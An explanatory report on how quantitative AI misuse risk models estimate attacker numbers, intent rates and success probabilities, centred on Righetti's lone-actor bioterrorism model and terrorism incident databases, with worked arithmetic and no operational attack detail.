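# How many people seek mass harm? Assumptions about malicious actors in quantitative AI misuse risk models

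## What do AI misuse risk models need to assume about attackers?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or developing a biological weapon. A misuse risk model estimates how much harm to expect in a year and how much of it AI would add. Two of the first detailed models were published in 2025. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models biological attacks and was produced at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models cybercrime and came from a project led by SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management.

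Misuse risk models need assumptions about attackers, because misuse requires someone who wants to do it. Most current safety practice focuses on capabilities instead, with AI companies testing whether a system can do a dangerous task and adding safeguards once it can. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that these capability thresholds cover only the source of the risk. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines for developers, says that misuse risk is "not a function of the model alone" and depends in part on attackers' motivations, resources and constraints. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that an assessment of hacking risk has to cover whether attackers would adopt the AI tool and what damage they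 could do with it.

An early calculation in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) estimated the deaths per attempted attack but not how often anyone would attempt one. It used scores from an OpenAI experiment in which 100 people completed five written planning tasks, half of them with a chatbot and the internet and half with the internet alone. Biosecurity experts graded the accuracy of the answers from 0 to 10. Walsh treated the grades as stand-ins for the chance of success at each of five steps, multiplied these chances together and applied the result to a hypothetical attack that kills 100,000 people. This gave 500 expected deaths per attempt without the chatbot and 1,700 with it. OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference between the groups, so the figures only illustrate the method. The extra 1,200 deaths per attempt would amount to 12 a year if there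 were one attempt per century, and 12,000 a year if there were ten attempts per year.

Trials with volunteers also cannot show how many people would attempt an attack, because researchers recruit the participants and give them the task. Their results can inform estimates of the chance of success. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 commentary from a Washington think tank, describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virus-recovery protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI made no significant difference to whether people completed multi-stage work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that automated tests, expert probing and human trials each carry their own assumptions about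 the attacker, and that evaluators should describe that attacker in more detail.

### The general formula

In their methodology, Murray and colleagues write misuse risk as a product of four factors:

Expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

Actors are the people or groups in a defined class who could attempt a given kind of attack, and the actor population is the number of them. An attempt is a sustained effort towards an attack, above a threshold that the modeller sets. Righetti sets it at roughly one month of work. The probability of success is the share of attempts that end in the harmful outcome. Harm per success is the average damage from that outcome, in deaths or dollars.

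Risk analysts in other industries usually consider three factors: how often a chain of events starts, how likely it is to finish, and how bad the outcome is. Murray and colleagues split the first factor into the number of actors and how often each one attacks, because AI could change each separately. It could draw in more actors by increasing the incentive to attack, and let each actor attack more often by speeding up their work.

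A modeller who counts an afternoon of internet searching as an attempt will find many more attempts, and a far lower success rate, than one who requires a month of work. Either threshold works if the modeller uses it for both the number of attempts and the success rate. If the thresholds differ, multiplying the two numbers gives a wrong estimate of how many attempts succeed.

Because these models multiply their factors, a tenfold error in any one factor produces a tenfold error in the result. Researchers can run trials to narrow their estimate of the success rate, but they have no comparable experiment for how many people want to commit mass murder. Similarly, Righetti notes that many specialists would keep terrorism analysis "semi-quantitative" because attacks are rare. Murray and colleagues defend explicit numbers in their cyber report, arguing that published figures let experts find exactly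 where they disagree, which a purely verbal assessment does not.

Models represent attackers in different ways. Righetti multiplies the number of capable people by the share who try each year. For cybercrime, Murray and colleagues multiply the number of actors who carry out a type of attack by the number of attacks each launches in a year, so the actor count already includes intent. A modeller can also use a single figure for the number of attempts, and a forecaster can estimate the probability of the whole outcome without stating how many potential attackers there are. Any of these can serve as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

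### From capable people to yearly attempts

Discussions of misuse often confuse four groups of people. The first could succeed because they have the skill, money and access, or would have them with AI's help. The second say in a survey or on a forum that they approve of mass harm. The third would make a serious attempt at some point if they had the means. The fourth make a serious attempt in a given year, and the formula requires the number of people in this group.

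These groups overlap, but none can substitute for another. Most people who could succeed don't want to, and most who voice approval never act on it. Someone with a private grievance may also act without endorsing an ideology. When Righetti uses data on beliefs, the number of believers has to be multiplied by the share of people who act violently on extreme beliefs in other settings.

The number of attempts depends on how many people are capable and on the intent rate, which is the share of an actor population that makes a serious attempt in a given year. Righetti calls this the radicalization rate, though it measures attempts rather than beliefs.

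The number of people who are capable of mass harm, or who approve of it, is a stock that a researcher could in principle count on a single day, whereas attempts are a flow, measured per year. Suppose that ten people in a population of a million would each make one attempt over the next forty years. The stock is ten, and the flow averages a quarter of an attempt a year. A modeller who used ten as the yearly number of attempts would overstate the yearly risk by a factor of forty.

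Rates of rare intent also need a unit that counts both people and time. A person-year is one person observed for one year, so a million people over ten years and ten million people over one year both make ten million person-years. Aviation regulators use flight hours in a similar way. The US rule that Murray and colleagues cite requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. For a sense of scale, Righetti gives the US homicide rate as 5 to 8 per 100,000 people a year, which is 50 to 80 per million person-years. Righetti's central estimates of the intent rate for epidemic attacks are all below one per million.

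The rate of attempts depends on how broadly a modeller defines the class of actors who might make them. If the class is a hundred times larger but the number of attempts is the same, the rate is a hundred times lower, so modellers must adjust a rate calculated for one class before using it for another.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a million people are capable of attempting an attack, the intent rate is 1 in 10 million a year, and 20% of attempts succeed. Multiplying the first two numbers gives 0.1 attempts a year, or one every ten years on average. Multiplying that by 20% gives 0.02 successes a year, which is one every fifty years on average, or about a 2% chance in any single year. If each success killed 10,000 people, the expected harm would be 200 deaths a year, although the actual toll would be zero in nearly every year.

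Treating "0.02 successes" a year as "a 2% chance" is an approximation. If successes occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^−λ, where λ is the expected count and e is about 2.718. This gives 1.98% when λ is 0.02 and 9.5% when λ is 0.1, so the count and the probability are close when the count is small. The gap widens as the count grows, and the chance is 63% when λ is 1 and 95% when λ is 3. Over fifty years, the imaginary attack has an expected count of one success, but the chance of at least one is 63%.

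Common kinds of cybercrime succeed many times a year, so the chance of at least one success is practically 100% and isn't a useful measure. Murray and colleagues therefore report expected yearly damage in dollars. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which can be wrong. If one attack inspires copycats, attempts cluster together and more years pass without any, so the chance of at least one event in a given year is lower than the formula gives for the same average count.

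### Baseline risk and uplift

Baseline risk is the estimated risk when attackers get no meaningful help from AI. In the cyber models of Murray and colleagues, baseline attackers may have an AI system, but one too weak to solve even the easiest of the modellers' test tasks. Uplift is how much AI assistance increases attackers' success, speed or numbers over the baseline. The cyber report distinguishes uplift in the chance of success, in the volume of attacks, and in access to bigger or better-defended targets. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) applies the word to observed cases, to mean how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it.

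The comparison depends on what the attacker already has. CSIS points out that the same model can create very different risks when used by a novice, a trained expert or a state programme, because each starts with different skills, materials and money.

Suppose that AI doubles the success rate in the invented example from 20% to 40%, so that expected successes rise from 0.02 to 0.04 a year. If AI doesn't change the number of people who try, the risk doubles at any intent rate, because the intent rate cancels out of the ratio. A modeller who needs only that ratio can ignore intent. The number of extra deaths, however, depends on the intent rate. AI adds 200 expected deaths a year if the rate is 1 in 10 million, and two if it is 1 in a billion. A company that weighs extra deaths against the cost of a safeguard needs the absolute figure, and so does a regulator with a risk limit in deaths or dollars.

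### Credible intervals and Monte Carlo simulation

No one knows these inputs precisely, so modellers give a range for each. A 90% credible interval is a range that, in the estimator's judgement, has a 90% chance of containing the true value. In Murray and colleagues' procedure, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. The interval describes the expert's uncertainty about the true value, not how much the number of attacks varies from year to year.

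Monte Carlo simulation can combine the ranges for the inputs. A computer draws a random value for each input, with likelier values coming up more often, then multiplies the draws and stores the answer. Righetti repeated this 100,000 times for the main results. The middle 90% of the stored answers is the credible interval for the result. Multiplying all the low ends together, and then all the high ends, would give too wide a range, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once.

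In the invented example, suppose the 90% intervals are 330,000 to 3 million for the number of capable people, 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 million for the intent rate, and 10% to 40% for the chance of success. Multiplying the three low ends gives 0.0003 successes a year, and multiplying the three high ends gives 1.2. A simulation that draws each input independently from a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) gives a median of 0.02 and a 90% interval of 0.0014 to 0.28. The intent rate accounts for about three quarters of the variance on the logarithmic scale.

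The average over all rounds is about 0.07, more than three times the median, because a minority of rounds have high draws. The top tenth of rounds supplies over 60% of the total. Expected harm depends on the average, so the highest intent rate a modeller considers plausible can matter more than the best guess. Running more rounds makes the percentiles more stable but cannot correct an interval that was wrong from the start.

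Righetti's model also assumes that an attacker's success at the laboratory work is independent of their success at the practical side of an attack. Experts and forecasters who reviewed a draft pointed out that a person able to do the laboratory work is probably also better than average at the practical side. Righetti responded by raising the practical success rate by hand instead of adding a formal correlation, to keep the model simple.

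## How does a population estimate become a yearly chance of a biological attack?

Righetti's model multiplies six quantities: the number of people in a class, the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, the intent rate, the chance that a released virus starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. Multiplying the first five gives the yearly chance of an epidemic, and including the sixth gives the expected deaths per year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sets out a similar product for biological attacks but gives no values for the number of attacks or the harm from each, so it produces no yearly risk. Righetti gives a value for every factor, so readers can check the arithmetic and see which classes of people the risk comes from.

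Righetti's model covers only epidemics caused by lone actors. A lone actor means one to five people who aim to cause harm and take no direction from a terrorist organisation or a state, though they may share its ideology. An epidemic means an outbreak of a transmissible disease that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. The model excludes states, larger groups, laboratory accidents and agents that don't spread from person to person. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, doesn't count as a lone actor because more than five of its members worked on weapons.

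Righetti chose lone actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could change their chances more. Righetti chose epidemics because few other attacks could kill more than 100,000 people. Because the results leave out other actors and attacks, they are closer to a lower bound on the biological risk from AI than to an estimate of the total.

### Three populations

Righetti sorts potential attackers into three classes: people with a doctorate in "wet-lab" (hands-on laboratory) biology; people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM); and everyone else who could pay for the equipment. The count for each class starts from American data. The table shows the product of Righetti's central inputs beside the final estimate.

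| Class | New US members a year | Effective years | Share with enough money | US-to-world multiplier | Product | Final estimate (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-lab biology PhDs | 2,600 | 16 | 60% | 3.5 | 87,000 | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) |
| STEM bachelors | 435,000 | 25 | 60% | 3.5 | 23 million | 20 million (10–40 million) |
| Others | 4 million | 40 | 30% | 4 | 192 million | 200 million (100–400 million) |

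A working life covers about 45 yearly cohorts, but Righetti counts fewer for graduates. American universities awarded far fewer of these degrees around 1980 than they do now, so Righetti treats 45 cohorts of biology PhDs as equivalent to 29 of today's size. Righetti then reduces the figure to 16 because laboratory methods have changed and older PhDs may lack current skills.

The money test is whether a person could afford a private laboratory. Published cost estimates vary widely, and Righetti uses about $30,000, with a range of $10,000 to $100,000. Roughly three quarters of Americans have a net worth above $10,000 and half above $100,000. Graduates tend to be richer than average, but terrorists tend to be young, and young people have less money. Righetti gives the age adjustment only about half its full weight, because some of the best-known educated attackers were between 35 and 55. One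 reviewer of the model asked why an attacker couldn't take out a loan.

The multiplier used to extend the US estimate to the rest of the world is the least certain step. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so scaling by population alone would give a multiplier of 25. Righetti uses about 3.5 because the country has a much larger share of the world's wealthy and highly educated people. By one estimate, it awards a third of all virology doctorates. The eleven countries with the most STEM graduates together produce 11 times as many as the United States alone, but only about 3.6 times as many if China and India are excluded. The multiplier therefore depends on how many Chinese and Indian graduates could afford the equipment.

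Righetti then compared the totals with private work by a biosecurity consultancy and raised the count of PhDs from about 100,000 to 150,000. These totals are still the best-supported numbers in the model. The interval for PhDs spans a factor of ten, and the intervals for the other two classes each span a factor of four. The intervals for the intent rate are much wider, spanning a factor of about a hundred.

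An error in the headcount may also matter less than it seems. One of Righetti's estimates of intent among STEM graduates divides a count of known cases by 21 million people over 30 years. Multiplying that rate by the same 21 million people gives the number of known cases per year, so the headcount cancels out. The headcount affects the result only when the intent rate comes from elsewhere, such as data on another kind of violence.

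### Effort and laboratory success

Making a virus takes practice, and many people who start would give up, run out of money or get caught before they had learned enough. Righetti therefore estimates a perseverance curve, which shows what share of the people who put in at least a month of effort would still be working after a given time. In the central estimate, half drop out with each doubling of time, so about 1/*t* of them last *t* months. About 32% reach three months, 16% six months, 8% a year and 4% two years. These figures are very uncertain, and the share still working after a year could be anywhere from 2% to 30%.

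The evidence for this curve is thin. Rose Hadshar, who gathered case data for Righetti, estimated from public accounts how long past plots took to prepare. At least 3 of 13 plots involving CBRN weapons (23%) lasted a year, as did at least 1 of 14 lone-actor plots (7%), most of which involved explosives. Many of these plots ended in arrest, so some of the plotters would have gone on for longer. But people who lose interest after a few weeks rarely appear in these accounts, which makes attackers look more patient than they are. As a rough check, Righetti also looked at how long people stick to diets and New Year's resolutions. The curves had a similar shape, but this is weak evidence about terrorists.

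The curve enters the model through the laboratory success rate, not as a separate factor. Righetti calculates that rate by combining the curve with estimates of how likely someone is to succeed after a given period. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) collected such estimates from biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters. The median estimates for a STEM graduate were 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year.

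On the central curve, 16% of people stop between three and six months, 8% stop between six months and a year, and 8% continue for at least a year. Weighting the success rates by these shares gives 0.13% + 0.28% + 0.56%, or about 1%. More than half of the successes come from people who continue for at least a year. This total matches Righetti's final estimate for STEM graduates, which has an interval of 0.1% to 4%. The estimate for biology PhDs is 20%, with an interval of 5% to 50%.

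Righetti uses a hypothetical example to show how AI could increase the expected number of successes without making anyone try for longer. Of ten people, eight try for one month, with a 10% chance of success each, and two try for three months, with a 50% chance each, so the expected number of successes is 1.8. If AI let people do three months' work in one, all ten would have a 50% chance, and the expected number would rise to five. To have a large effect on STEM graduates, an AI system would have to help those who would otherwise quit within three to six months.

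The model's number of "capable" people is the number who would succeed if everyone in the class tried with the patience of a typical attacker, not the number who have the skills today. This is because the success rate already accounts for people who give up.

### The baseline by hand

The remaining inputs are the practical success rate, the intent rate and the chance of an epidemic. Righetti derives the intent rates from past plots, other kinds of violence, forecasts and surveys of belief, and gives PhDs the highest rate. The next table multiplies the point values together, once for the baseline and once for the main AI scenario.

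| Class | Laboratory success | Practical success | Capable people | Intent per million a year | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | | | | | |
| Wet-lab biology PhDs | 20% | 67% | 20,000 | 0.3 | 0.60% |
| STEM bachelors | 1% | 26% | 52,000 | 0.03 | 0.16% |
| Others | 0.1% | 26% | 52,000 | 0.01 | 0.05% |
| **With AI** | | | | | |
| Wet-lab biology PhDs | 40% | 67% | 40,000 | 0.3 | 1.21% |
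| STEM bachelors | 11% | 26% | 572,000 | 0.06 | 3.43% |
| Others | 1% | 26% | 520,000 | 0.02 | 1.04% |

The baseline rows add up to about a 0.8% chance of an attack each year, or about one attack every 120 years. Righetti puts the chance that a release starts an epidemic at 20%, based on private conversations with experts and three rough guesses whose product is 16%. Multiplying 0.8% by 20% gives a 0.16% yearly chance of an epidemic. Righetti reports 0.15%, with a 90% interval of 0.02% to 1.4%. Biology PhDs make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model but account for about three quarters of this risk.

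Righetti's tables don't give the number of attempts a year, but it can be calculated from the same numbers. If the intent rates apply to everyone in each class, the model implies about 0.05 attempts a year by PhDs, 0.6 by STEM graduates and 2 by others, or about 2.6 worldwide. Roughly one in 330 of these would end in the release of a virus. Righetti defines the intent rate for people who could succeed, and under that definition the model gives no estimate of how many others try and fail. But the laboratory success rate is an average over everyone who starts, including those who soon give up, so an intent rate for the whole class fits it better.

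One row of Righetti's results tables misleadingly labels the practical success rates of 67% and 26% as the share of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". The section that derives these rates presents them as success rates, and the calculation works only if they are. Taking the label literally would mean using 33% and 74%, which gives more than 300,000 capable people instead of the 89,000 Righetti reports. Some inputs also differ between tables. Practical success for non-PhDs is 26% in the detailed tables and 33% in the summary, and laboratory success for "others" is either 0.1% or 0.05%. Swapping these values changes the baseline chance of an epidemic by about 0.01 percentage points or less.

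### Why the simulation gives different numbers

Righetti's reported figures are medians from a Monte Carlo simulation, so they need not equal the product of the point values. The simulated yearly chances of an attack are 0.35% for PhDs, 0.1% for STEM graduates and 0.05% for others. These add up to 0.5%, but the reported chance of an attack by anyone is 1%.

Part of the difference comes from the point values, some of which are closer to averages than to medians. The median of a lognormal distribution is the square root of the product of the two ends of its interval. The interval for PhDs' laboratory success is 5% to 50%, which gives a median of 16%, compared with the point value of 20%. Using the median for every PhD input gives a 0.38% chance of an attack, close to the simulated 0.35% and well below the 0.60% in the table.

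Adding the classes together has the opposite effect. Each class falls below its own median in half of the simulated rounds, but if the draws are independent, all three do so in only one round in eight. In most rounds at least one class has a fairly high value, so the median of the total is higher than the sum of the three medians. The two effects partly offset each other, which helps explain why a hand calculation comes so close to the reported result.

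The distinction matters more for deaths. Righetti assumes 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, and multiplying that by 0.15% gives 3,750 deaths a year. The headline figure is 2,000, with an interval of 146 to 35,000. Righetti calls this figure "expected deaths", but it is the median of the simulated results. A lognormal distribution with that median and interval has a mean of about 8,000, which would be the expected number of deaths.

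### The AI scenario

The main AI scenario begins with two hypothetical test results. In a randomised trial, AI access raises the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus of moderate difficulty within three months by ten percentage points. In a separate exercise, STEM graduates with AI write attack plans that a panel of judges rates 7 out of 9 on average. Righetti assumes that the developer has added no further safeguards, because the aim is to estimate the value of safeguards.

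Righetti raises the laboratory success rate from 1% to 11% for STEM graduates, from 20% to 40% for PhDs, and from 0.1% to 1% for others. With these rates, the hand calculation gives a 5.7% yearly chance of an attack and a 1.14% chance of an epidemic, for which Righetti reports 1.05%, with an interval of 0.15% to 12.75%. Median deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The extra 12,000 deaths amount to a loss of about $100 billion at the US government's value of roughly $8.75 million per life.

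The simulated number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because nearly all the newly capable people come from classes with low intent rates. The number of capable PhDs only doubles. STEM graduates' share of the risk rises from about a fifth to three fifths.

Part of the sevenfold increase comes from higher assumed intent rather than greater skill. Righetti doubles the intent rate for STEM graduates and others, reasoning that more people might try if they knew AI had improved their chances, but leaves the rate for PhDs unchanged. This doubles the implied number of attempts, from about 2.6 to 5.2 a year. Neither test measured the change in intent, and without it the hand calculation gives about 0.7% instead of 1.14%.

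The practical success rates stay the same, even though better planning is half of the scenario. Righetti reasons that people who succeed in the laboratory only because of AI would be less able, on average, than those who succeed without it. They would therefore do worse at the practical side, and AI's help with planning would roughly make up for this. That is plausible, but it means that a score of 7 out of 9 doesn't change the practical success rates in the model.

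A ten-point gain in the laboratory trial also does not by itself justify a ten-point gain in the model. The trial measures success among paid volunteers who have a working laboratory and three months to use it. The model's 11% is meant to be an average over real attackers, only about 32% of whom would last three months. If nobody succeeded sooner, those who lasted that long would need an average success rate of about 34% to bring the overall figure to 11%. If AI instead gave STEM graduates an 11% chance of success after three months, 20% after six and 30% after a year, the perseverance curve would give an overall rate of about 6%. The rate could be higher if AI also encouraged people to persist or let some succeed in under three months.

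Experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that it is hard to quantify how much AI improves biological capability, because biological data are uncertain and the work relies partly on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing.

In a second scenario, AI also helps identify a virus that could cause an epidemic. Righetti raises the chance that a release starts an epidemic from 20% to 30%, and deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises slightly, from 1.05% to 1.3%, but median deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. The numbers of capable people and attempts don't change, so the whole increase comes from what happens after a release.

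### Is education the right way to divide attackers?

Righetti divides attackers by education because bioterrorism researchers discuss expertise at length and governments publish statistics on degrees. Education also suits the available experiments, since a trial that recruits STEM graduates produces a success rate for that group. Righetti acknowledges that one could instead divide attackers by wealth or by how good they are at getting things done.

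A degree is a crude guide to ability, however. A 1% success rate among STEM graduates could mean that each has a 1% chance, or that one in a hundred is almost certain to succeed and the rest cannot. The model treats these cases alike, which is accurate only if ability and intent are unrelated within the class. If only the most able 1% could succeed, and they were twice as likely to try as other STEM graduates, the average intent rate for the class would barely change but the risk from it would double. The most able graduates could also be less likely to try, because they have more to lose, and the risk would then be lower.

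Sources disagree about whether people with more technical training are more or less likely to want to carry out an attack. *Dark Speculation* (2025) attributes to the writer Holden Karnofsky the view that the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who want to use one hardly overlap. On this view, the danger of AI is that it would give the skills to people who already have the motive. Righetti, by contrast, assumes that biology PhDs have ten times the intent rate of STEM graduates, reasoning that they are more aware that such an attack is possible and may be more willing to try something they could succeed at. Several reviewers thought that people with technical degrees would be less likely to radicalise, while others argued that they would be more likely to.

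This choice has a large effect on how much AI appears to raise the risk. If PhDs had the same baseline intent rate as STEM graduates, the hand calculation would give a baseline risk of about 0.05% a year instead of 0.16%. The risk with AI would fall by a much smaller proportion, from 1.14% to 0.92%. AI would then multiply the risk by about 17 instead of 7, with the same AI system and trial results.

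People can also move between classes over time. Righetti ends the perseverance curve at two years because a STEM graduate prepared to spend longer on laboratory skills could take a PhD instead. Within those two years, Righetti applies the same curve to every class, although someone with a PhD who expects to succeed may well keep trying for longer.

Alternatively, a modeller could measure capability by how much time, money and effort an attack would take someone. A forum post, *a call for a quantitative report card for ai bioterrorism*, argues that this is better than classing people as capable or not, since a determined person could eventually find much of the same information without AI. The modeller would then estimate how far AI reduces what an attack takes, and how many people would attempt one at that reduced level. Righetti's perseverance curve already does something similar for time,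 but the intent rate is a separate input that does not automatically rise as the work gets easier.

Another option is to place actors on a continuous scale of their power to carry out an attack. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) cites a 2020 model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson in which this power follows a power law, with many weak actors and a few powerful ones. In such a model, making several steps easier has much the same effect as reducing the number of steps an attacker must complete. A continuous scale avoids the sudden jump from a 1% to a 20% success rate when someone finishes a doctorate. But there are no official statistics on how this power is distributed, so the modeller would have to guess the shape of the distribution, including how many people are near the point where a little help from AI would be enough.

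## What can records of past attacks and plots tell us?

Records of past attacks and plots are the most direct evidence of how often people attempt mass harm. Work on AI and biological risk relies mainly on four sources, three of them from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. The largest is the Global Terrorism Database, which covers attacks with any weapon in which a non-state actor used or threatened illegal violence to pursue a political, economic, religious or social goal through fear. It holds more than 200,000 attacks since 1970, according to START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021). Only 38 of those up to 2019 involved biological weapons.

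START's other two databases cover only events involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced the older one, the Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors. Its successor is the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database, which this section calls the CBRN database. START compiles it entirely from public sources, without restricted government files or interviews with investigators (Binder, 2025, *Foundational Datasets*). The fourth source is W. Seth Carus's *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (2001), a set of case histories from the US National Defense University.

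| Source | Years | Cases | Plots that ended early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Terrorism Database | From 1970 | Over 200,000 terrorist attacks | Mostly left out |
| POICN | 1990–2017 | 517 CBRN events | Included |
| CBRN database | 1990–2024 | 593 CBRN events | Included |
| Carus | 20th century | 14 cases of terrorist interest in biological weapons, among others | Included |

All four sources are somewhat out of date. START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* (2024) was last updated on 31 December 2024, and START supplies the full data on request. Carus's study ends with the 20th century, and Righetti's 2025 report still cites a 2020 edition of the Global Terrorism Database. Cases also become public late, so START's researchers searched back to 2000 for events they had missed. The CBRN database lists at most ten events for any year since 2017, but some recent cases may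 not have come to light yet.

In Righetti's model, someone who works on a weapon for two months and then gives up has still made an attempt, so it matters whether a database includes unfinished plots. Righetti warns that the Global Terrorism Database may leave out plots that police foiled or plotters abandoned. The CBRN databases include them, but they also include much weaker cases. When POICN's creators presented their data in War on the Rocks, the "plot" category ranged from a group discussing the possibility of a CBRN weapon to a failed attempt to get one. A discussion falls well short of the month of sustained work that Righetti requires. START's newer database of American cases includes successful, failed and foiled events, according to its *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States Data Codebook* (2026).

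The CBRN database also includes only events with some sign of an ideological motive, which excludes many people acting on private grievances. Four of the five toxin attacks on US presidents since 2012 are missing for this reason. START has begun a separate database of criminal CBRN events, with 71 so far, mostly from 2014 to 2023. Individuals were responsible for 87% of these, compared with 14% of the ideological events. A model of lone actors that uses only the ideological cases therefore leaves out many relevant people.

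### What the CBRN counts measure

Righetti uses the CBRN database to estimate how often attackers overcome practical obstacles. Righetti describes its cases as 581 attempts to obtain a CBRN weapon, of which 263 succeeded. The next table compares these figures with those in Binder's report. Binder gives some totals only as percentages, so the table converts them into approximate counts.

| Events | Righetti: total | Righetti: "successful" | Binder: total | Binder: attacks or attempted attacks |
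|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 581 | 263 (45%) | 593 | 284 (48%) |
| Biological | 130 | 26 (20%) | about 132 | 28 (21%) |
| By individuals | 82 | 21 (26%) | about 84 | not given |
| Biological, by individuals | 48 | 10 (21%) | not given | not given |

The totals are close enough to suggest that Righetti used a slightly earlier version of the same data. If so, Righetti's 263 "successful" events are probably those that reached an attack or attempted attack, although Righetti treats them as cases in which someone obtained a weapon. Binder's table of ideologies has a "success" column that divides attacks and attempted attacks by all events. Cults, for example, have 27 attacks among 44 events, or 61%. The two counts of attacks differ by 21 while the totals differ by only 12, so START may also have reclassified some older cases.

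On this definition, a group that tried to use a weapon has succeeded even if it hurt nobody, and a group that obtained a weapon but never tried to use it has failed. Only 65 of the 284 attacks (23%, or 11% of all events) are known to have killed anyone through the CBRN agent itself. The 20% figure for biological events combines several reasons for stopping, including arrest, lack of skill and a change of mind, so it is weak evidence about any one of them.

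By Righetti's account, the terrorists acquired a biological weapon in eight of the 14 terrorist cases in Carus's histories, or 57%. Righetti considers this too high for the model, partly because successes are easier to observe and partly because the cases don't specifically concern viruses. The CBRN database is not specific to viruses either. About half of its biological events involve toxins, which are poisons made by living things and do not spread from person to person. Binder found no biological attack since 2011 that used anything other than a toxin. Of the 48 biological cases involving individuals, only 13 remain once toxins are excluded.

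The events are also not independent. In 1998 the Chinese government reported 22 events by a single group, which made that year look unusually active. Binder traces the three main surges in attacks to Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 43% of all attacks took place during an active insurgency. A modeller who treats each attack as a separate decision would overcount the people who decide to pursue such weapons.

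### Why the counts can mislead

Many plots never become public. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the toxin ricin in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some specialists Righetti consulted felt strongly that more than ten people a year intended to use it, which is over 30 times the rate of public incidents. Police may choose not to publicise a case, and American state and local agencies have no general duty to report an ideological plot they have stopped.

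Part of the gap may arise because Righetti used Wikipedia's list. Binder's percentages imply that the criminal database contains about 20 ricin events, most of them from a single decade. If 62% were US cases, as in the database as a whole, there were about 12, or roughly one a year. That is about three times the rate on Wikipedia's list. The specialists' figure is still far higher, and no published data can confirm it.

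Under-recording is probably worse outside the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people but 21% of the events in the CBRN database. If the whole world had events at the American rate, the database would hold about 3,000 instead of 593. Some of the difference could be real. But START's related database of perpetrators also has a high share of individual Americans, and Binder thinks the openness of US courts is the more likely explanation for that share.

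Another problem is that successful attacks are easier to observe than failed plots. Suppose that START had recorded every biological attack but only one in ten of the plots that ended earlier. The 104 recorded failures in Righetti's count would represent 1,040 actual failures. There would be about eight times as many attempts but still 26 attacks, so the success rate would fall from 20% to 2.4%.

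In this example, the two errors cancel if a modeller takes both the number of attempts and the success rate from the database, but not if the success rate comes from elsewhere. Righetti's laboratory success rates come mainly from surveys of experts and forecasters, while the intent rates partly reflect recorded cases. If the records miss most attempts and the modeller doesn't correct for this, the estimated risk will be too low.

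Records also omit people who would have tried to cause harm if it had been easier. For example, 100 people might try to build a weapon if it took a month, but only five if it took two years. While it takes two years, even a perfect database would contain only five attempts. That number is right for estimating today's risk, but it could be far too low if AI shortens the work.

Some evidence suggests that attackers change their plans when a weapon proves difficult. Binder counts 32 known cases of plotters abandoning a CBRN plot, and at least 12 of these led to a plot with conventional weapons. In 2016, for example, a British couple planned to use ricin, then turned to a bomb. Binder suggests that many successful conventional attackers may also have considered CBRN weapons first, though no one has shown this. The records would list such attackers only as bombers or gunmen.

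Not every bomber should be counted as a potential bioterrorist, however. Righetti notes that many terrorists want publicity for a cause, and that a bombing or an assassination may serve this aim better than a disease that could also kill their supporters. Their choice would not necessarily change if biological weapons became easier to make.

### What can be learned from zero events?

Few terrorists have pursued biological weapons for mass murder, and Righetti notes that those few focused on agents that don't cause epidemics. The recorded number of lone graduates who have tried to build an epidemic virus may well be zero. A count of zero would limit how high the true rate is likely to be, but it wouldn't show that the rate is zero.

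If attempts occur independently at a rate *r* per person-year, the chance of seeing none in *N* person-years is e^−*rN*. This chance is 5% when *rN* is about 3, so if no attempts were seen, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*N*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one attempt would have been above 95%.

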